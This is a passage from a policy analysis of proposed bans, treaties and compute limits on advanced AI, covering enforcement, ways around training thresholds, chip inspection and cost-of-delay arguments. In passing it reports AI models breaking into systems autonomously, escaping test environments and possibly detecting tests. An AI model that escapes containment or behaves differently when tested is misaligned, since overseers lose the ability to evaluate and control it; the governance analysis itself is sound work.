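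Existing models have at least one of the skills. Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents both broke into real systems without a person directing each step. The draft would not outlaw these models for having that skill, but it would criminalize work designed to materially improve such a skill. If a skill materially improved unintentionally, the law would presume that the developer had run a substantial risk. The developer would be guilty of recklessness if a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead.

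This could stop far more than superintelligence. Finding a flaw in a program in order to fix it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit, so a company that trains a better programming model will often get a better hacking model too. The draft covers this overlap by requiring ministers to regulate abilities likely to produce "transferable gains" in a listed skill. It also requires the burden on developers to be proportionate to the risk. Depending on how ministers balanced those duties, the law could let programming models improve slowly or freeze them at their current level.

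The ban on automated AI research conflicts with OpenAI's plans. The company wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under the draft, a British laboratory with the same aim would break the law as soon as it began the work, because the offence covers pursuing the aim as well as achieving it.

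A laboratory could still use AI in research if people kept control of the agenda. The ban covers AI that shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research when no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore have an AI run experiments that a researcher designed, but could not let it choose its own experiments and move from one to the next without approval. For the skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for approving research, so a laboratory might comply by having someone click "approve" on plans that nobody had time to read.

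Government inspectors could enter premises other than homes, copy records and require a company to let them operate its systems. They could also forbid the company from watching their tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. That wouldn't help if the model detected that it was being tested. The draft also contains a conditional limit in addition to its prohibition. If a skill was approaching a dangerous level, ministers could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule.

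Under the draft, an individual who developed or deployed a superintelligence, or pursued automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would normally have to order the model's weights and all copies destroyed. The penalty for ignoring the required precautions still needs correcting because it refers to the wrong subsection, which covers the minister's duty to review the rules.

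British law would apply only to activities with a substantial part of their technical, computational, operational or organisational steps in the UK. A company whose researchers designed a training run in London and sent it to a data centre abroad would probably still be covered, but it would be free to continue if it moved the researchers abroad too.

The government opposes the ban but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks on the day Sobel introduced the bill (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Backbench bills very rarely become law without government support. The MPs and peers who asked Burnham to back this one included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, so the idea at least has support outside the campaign groups.

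### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want to bind governments, because a company can leave a country that bans its work. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council. The ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and the approval requirement above 10²² would apply to everyone in the coalition's countries, including governments.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip from 2023, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run on all 16 would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a single hidden cluster of this size could therefore commit small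 violations, but a run above the ban would be very slow.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

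If a country broke the treaty, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions to stop the spread of weapons, which have included sabotage and air strikes. The treaty's final penalty could therefore be an act of war against a nuclear power. The threat would be more credible against a small country than against either of the treaty's two leading members.

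The three main American bills short of a ban are easier to apply because officials would judge particular models instead of a category fixed in advance. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills was law in early December 2026. They would give the regulator so much discretion that one who thought the danger was exaggerated might never block anything. The treaty would make a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations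 illegal even if every official thought it harmless.

### How compute thresholds erode

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will cross it. The compute needed is commonly approximated as six operations per model weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would forbid that run, but the run would fall below the thresholds in the Sanders–Casar bill and the July FRONTIER Act.

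Computation is only a rough guide to danger, though, and it becomes less reliable over time because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, which let the same number of operations produce a more capable model. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years achieves as much as a run of *C* × *gᵗ* operations would have at the start. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that *g* has historically been about 3. At that rate, a run capped at 10²⁴ operations would achieve after four years what took about 8 × 10²⁵ at the start.

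The rate may now be higher, because AI systems do more of the research than they did in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure can't be used as *g*, because Epoch's example measures the cost of answering questions with a finished model, and prices also fall when chips get cheaper. It is still a reason to test a threshold against rates well above 3.

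| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after four years | Years until it is worth 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁸ | 2 |

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to compensate. With threefold annual gains, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. By then the ban, as well as the monitoring, would cover university laboratories. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would shrink to about a fifth of one chip, in the range of a high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

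A slow procedure for changing a threshold could leave it out of date. Governments could adjust the treaty's thresholds after it took effect. The 2025 Senate bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations but allows a new definition if Congress approves a rule from the energy secretary. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and Congress took 18 months to approve a rule, developers could by then do about five times as much with the same number of operations.

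Scher and colleagues' main answer is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. If this reduced the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, it would be about 25 years, instead of just over four, before a 10²⁴ run could match what a 10²⁶ run achieved at the start. How long the treaty lasts therefore depends much more on the research ban than on the exact threshold. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

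### Ways around a limit on training

A developer can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on a narrow task, giving it tools, or letting it compute for longer before answering. Scher and colleagues worry about methods that make this later computation much more effective. An open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, already exceeds the treaty's limit on new training. Someone could download it and improve it with less than 10²² operations, and they wouldn't need permission if the law counted only the new training.

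The law would therefore have to count the computation that went into the original model and add together successive runs. Otherwise, a developer could split a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations into slightly more than 100 small ones, each continuing where the last one stopped. But then a hospital that adapted a downloaded model to summarise patient notes would have all 5 × 10²⁴ of the model's operations counted against it, and would break the law unless it had an exemption for specialised uses. The Sanders–Casar summary instead covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level performance, so a developer would have to predict what strangers will do with its model.

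Once a company has released a model's weights, no later law can recall every copy. The Senate bill mentioned above, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, counts open-source release as deployment, so it would apply before the first download. The British draft's order to destroy all copies would work for a company's own servers but not for a copy in another country. The difficulty of recalling copies is a reason to act before a dangerous model exists, as supporters of a prohibition argue. Any limit introduced now would also leave the models already available in circulation, and they will become more useful as people find better ways to run them.

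Developers can also spread training across several sites. A run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days would need about 320 H100s. These could be split into 20 groups of 16, each of which would comply on its own with the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. The run would be less efficient because the groups would have to exchange updates over the internet, which is slower than the links inside a data centre. But a government willing to wait a year could accept a large loss of efficiency. Inspectors would have to discover that the groups were working together, perhaps from their internet traffic or from someone involved.

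### What inspectors could check

Large projects are fairly easy to find. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. That is enough to show up in electricity records and probably in satellite images. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period would take about 450 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary commercial buildings use. Electricity records are therefore a good way to find frontier projects, but not projects just above the treaty's limit.

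Chips are the best thing to count because they are expensive and specialised, and few companies make them. New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Scher and colleagues stress that the absolute number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99 percent of them, 100,000 would still be missing, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The missing chips would probably be spread among many owners, but a government could have deliberately hidden a large share of them.

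Even after finding a chip, inspectors would still have to tell whether it was being used for training or ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of it involves a model generating attempts at a task, which resembles ordinary use. Remote checks are at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues expect owners could get around them, for example by refusing to update a chip's software. Physical access works better but could expose trade secrets or military work. Both governments would have to accept that risk for the treaty to work as its designers intend.

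The treaty's limits on research most affect how long it lasts, but they are also the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services to watch for secret projects. With so few qualified people, a large secret programme would be risky, since one defector could expose it. But a new algorithm may take only a few people and some small experiments to develop, and it fits on a memory stick.

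Even perfect inspection would only give other governments warning. A country that expelled its inspectors could start training on chips it already had, and with 100,000 of them it could exceed the treaty's limit a hundredfold in a month. Other governments would have that month to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

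A simpler limit would be to halt construction of new data centres, as the Sanders bill from March 2026 would do until Congress passed AI legislation. This would be easier to verify, because construction is visible, but it would do less. It would slow the growth of computing power in America without controlling how companies used the chips they already had.

Verification looks good enough to support a limit on the largest training runs (roughly 10²⁶ operations or more) if governments agree to inspections. A decades-long ban at 10²⁴ would require much more confidence in chip accounting and research monitoring than is justified so far. But governments don't need to detect every violation, because a secret project that has to use a few hundred scattered chips and avoid hiring known researchers will move more slowly than an open one, and each extra month gives someone another chance to report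 it.

### Where international talks stand

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 was the most obvious opportunity for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, to agree on limits. Sanders and Khanna urged Trump to use it. So did Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, Roll Call reports. Other governments have kept asking for basic international arrangements since then, which suggests that the visit produced nothing close to a limit on training.

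On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

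Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

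None of these proposals would cap training or count chips, but they could be a useful first stage. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and measures to build confidence, as past arms control agreements did. After sharing incident reports for a few years, governments would know more about how each other's laboratories worked and might find inspections easier to accept. But this would take time, and with efficiency tripling each year, a two-year delay would let a given amount of training computation achieve what had previously taken nine times as much.

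British supporters of a ban disagree with their government about whether domestic law or international agreement should come first. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham also wanted him to use the G20 presidency, but to seek an international agreement against superintelligence. ControlAI sees a domestic ban as the first step towards such an agreement. Burnham, however, has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

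## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk

Limits on AI could lead to deaths as well as prevent them. If advanced AI would cure common diseases, each year of delay means another year of deaths that it would have prevented. The fifth step in the argument for limits is to judge whether a limit does more good than harm, which requires governments to compare these deaths with the ones the limit would prevent.

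One way to weigh the cost of delay against the risk is to calculate expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability. A fuller version of the earlier test for limits separates the chance that a limit holds, now called *q*, from *d*, the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe if the limit holds. If *V* is the value of what a catastrophe would destroy and *C* is the value of the benefits lost through the delay, the limit is worth having when *q* × *d* × *V* is greater than *C*.

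The chance *q* depends mostly on inspections and on whether rival countries join. The value of *d* is large if researchers are close to a method of controlling advanced AI and need a few more years, and zero if they can learn only from the systems that the limit forbids. It could even be negative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended, which might be riskier than steady progress. *V* includes at least everyone now alive, and far more people if future generations count. *C* covers lost medical progress, lost income and any harm done by enforcement.

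### A worked example

For illustration, suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, and a ten-year delay would cut its probability from 10 percent to 5 percent. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented half of those deaths, 300 million people would die because of the delay. A limit that is certain to hold would save more than that, 5 percent of 8.2 billion, or 410 million lives in expectation. With an even chance of holding, it would save only 205 million. The chance of holding has to be at least about 73 percent for the limit to save as many lives as the delay loses.

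The other assumptions matter just as much. Each row after the first changes one of them, and all figures are in millions of lives.

| Assumption | Saved if the limit is certain to hold | Saved if it has an even chance | Lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 410 | 205 | 300 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 820 | 410 | 300 |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, not half | 410 | 205 | 60 |
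| Narrow AI supplies two-thirds of the medical benefits anyway | 410 | 205 | 100 |
| Delay cuts the risk only from 10% to 8% | 164 | 82 | 300 |
| Delay buys no safety progress | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Counting a single future generation is enough to justify the limit, even if it has only an even chance of holding. For people born centuries from now, the main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might end humanity first. If that background risk were 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk while removing five. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed AI risk against background risk and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

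The medical benefits are hard to predict. New drugs have to go through slow clinical trials, but that alone does not make delaying AI less harmful. If patients would get a drug in 2035 without the delay and in 2045 with it, they still wait ten more years. The delay does less harm only if something else saves them in the meantime. Narrow AI, built for tasks such as designing drugs or reading scans, might do so, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow new specialised systems. But nobody knows how much of medicine these systems could transform without the general reasoning ability that the treaty is meant to restrict.

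Whether a limit is worth having also depends on how it would fail, not only on how likely it is to fail. The example assumes that delay would cause just as many deaths if the limit failed as if it held. This could happen if law-abiding companies stopped work while a secret project built a dangerous system and kept its benefits to itself. But if the limit collapsed at once and everyone resumed work, the medical benefits would return along with the danger. With an even chance of the limit holding, the expected number of deaths from delay would then be 150 million instead of 300 million, and the limit would be worth having.

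Counting lives also ignores how much longer each person would have lived. Most people who die of disease are old. Suppose a cure would give each of them ten more years, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person. The delay then loses 3 billion years of life, and even the limit with a 50% chance of holding saves 8.2 billion. If AI could stop ageing, however, an old person would lose about as much by missing the cure as a young one, and the original comparison would stand. The case for speed is therefore much stronger if AI brings radical life extension than if it only cures particular diseases.

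### Extra income and longer lives

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction this would justify. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but also has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Under these assumptions, society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

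Jones puts the value of a year of life in America at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, growth divided by risk is 10, so society should use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so society should never start using AI.

How long society should continue in the first case depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people are. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. In Jones's model, the best choice when γ is 1 is to use AI for 40 years, after which people would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. When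 γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and the total risk of extinction would be 4 percent.

In his second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, so people live 200 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

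| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, and economists often use higher values. At those values, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can benefit people. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets the chance of dying from AI. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on greater wealth.

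With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if it does, because all later generations would live longer too. These figures are for adopting AI now rather than never. Someone who cared about all those generations and could make AI safer by waiting ten years would have good reason to wait, since they would lose only ten years of a very long future.

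Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk, an option his model leaves out. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause for safety work. Houlden also allows for economic growth from sources other than AI, and finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later assumed that companies would develop AI and asked how much society should spend to make it safer. The paper starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when America gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

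In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction is 1 percent over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, typically because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These figures count only people now alive. If one future generation also counts, the best level of spending in the main case rises to 29.5 percent.

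Jones's results depend on an assumption about how effective the spending would be, so they do not show that anyone knows how to use the money well. If money could make AI safe without a delay, a limit would add little. But by the same values, a fall of five percentage points in the risk of death would be worth $500,000 to each American, or about six years of GDP per head. A limit that achieved this would be worthwhile unless it cost an enormous amount of income or led to a large number of deaths.

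### How long to wait

Bostrom makes the medical case for speed most directly, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a breakthrough everyone now alive will eventually die.

His calculation covers only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let them live with the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, their life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Launching superintelligence gives people more expected years than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

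Few people propose never building superintelligence under any conditions, so the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on how long to wait are more useful. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. In the paper's basic model, the best time to launch is roughly when another year of waiting would reduce the risk of catastrophe by no more than a person's chance of dying of something else that year. If the risk shrinks by a tenth every year, the best delay in the model is about eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. For a starting risk of 5 percent, it is best not to delay at all.

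These delays are too short, because Bostrom's model uses a death rate that is too high for the near future. He assumes a constant 2.5 percent a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the population a year, since most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With 0.75 percent in his formula, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from zero to almost five years for a starting risk of 10 percent. The true best delays would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but they would still be far longer than Bostrom's.

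In his fuller models, the best delay in the original 20 percent case grows to 2.6 years if people value each year 3 percent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If, on top of that, people are averse to gambling with their lives, it rises back to about a year.

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built a highly capable system but before they deploy it widely, because they could then study the actual system. In most of his scenarios, the pause should last from a few months to a few years. His position is closer to the case for limits triggered by evidence than to a prohibition or unrestricted development. But it assumes that developers can safely study such a system before release, which MIRI doubts. The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 are evidence against this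 assumption.

A medical breakthrough that did not require superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds beforehand. Supporters of limits therefore have a strong reason to protect and fund narrow medical AI.

The best delay also depends on a person's age. In the worked example, the delay cuts everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by five percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1 percent chance of dying from other causes in the next ten years, so the delay is clearly in her interest. An 80-year-old has a more than 50 percent chance of dying from other causes in that time. If AI would have prevented half of those deaths, the delay raises his chance of dying from them by more than 25 points. Bostrom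 suggests that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, since grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would want AI sooner for their grandparents' sake.

Bostrom does not think his analysis supports any particular policy on its own, partly because a real pause could go wrong, for example by becoming permanent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, still considers the paper dangerous. He objects that it leaves out future people, the focus of much of Bostrom's earlier work, and most of what living people want apart from their own wellbeing. Many people want humanity to continue after their deaths, and living longer themselves would not make up for losing that future.

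Commenting on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom told another critic that he does not claim that only existing people matter, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethical view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a government that used the delays in his paper as a guide would leave out future people, who have the most to lose from extinction.

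### Objections to expected-value reasoning

Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether, partly because nobody knows the probabilities. Jones calls his own yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", yet in his model it is best to use AI for decades if the risk is 1 percent and not to use it at all if the risk is 2 percent.

A modest response is to find the probability at which the answer changes. In the worked example, a limit that is certain to hold must cut the risk by at least 3.7 percentage points to be worth its cost. Someone who puts the entire risk at half a percent can reject that limit without a more precise estimate, but someone who puts it at 50 percent still has to estimate how much of the risk the delay would remove.

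Another method is to choose, without using probabilities, the policy whose worst possible mistake is least bad. In the example, the worst mistake with a limit is losing 300 million people to an unnecessary delay, and the worst mistake without one is losing 8.2 billion people to a catastrophe that the delay would have prevented. This method favours the limit, but it would do so even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. A government that applied it consistently would have to make huge sacrifices to avoid almost any imaginable disaster.

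AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, wants to move the debate away from such calculations. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken AI governance. Rules that make developers accountable do not require anyone to agree on the chance of extinction. But such rules, like the laws against hacking, would do little to prevent extinction if they only punished people after the harm was done.

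A different problem is that very large stakes can make a tiny change in probability outweigh everything else. As Häggström recalls, Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" was worth at least 100 million lives. This implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so a delay that led to 300 million deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by three millionths of a percentage point. Nobody could tell whether a policy had lowered the risk by that much or raised it. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

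In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that would require extreme sacrifices from living people. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results support them, since his main case gives no weight to future generations. Their objection is also weak against the worked example, because neither a five-point fall in risk nor a population of 8.2 billion is extreme.

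Others think some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Scher and colleagues take this view of a 10 percent chance of extinction, and Russell would cap the chance of extinction at perhaps one in 100 million a year. A fixed ceiling prevents companies from justifying a dangerous system with optimistic promises about its benefits, but it also rules out real benefits. A system with ten times Russell's maximum risk would kill about 820 people a year in expectation. The ceiling would forbid it even if it saved 30 million people a year.

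The last objection is that AI companies are imposing the risk on people without their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The benefit is too trivial for the example to answer Bostrom's comparison with surgery, but surgeons also get their patients' consent before operating. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

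Supporters of speed can reply that people with cancer have not consented to a delay either. The strength of this reply depends on whether killing people is worse than failing to save them. In expected-value reasoning, 300 million deaths from untreated disease count as much as 300 million deaths caused by AI. Many people think killing is worse, and would want the expected benefits of going ahead to be much larger than the expected deaths before letting a company take the risk.
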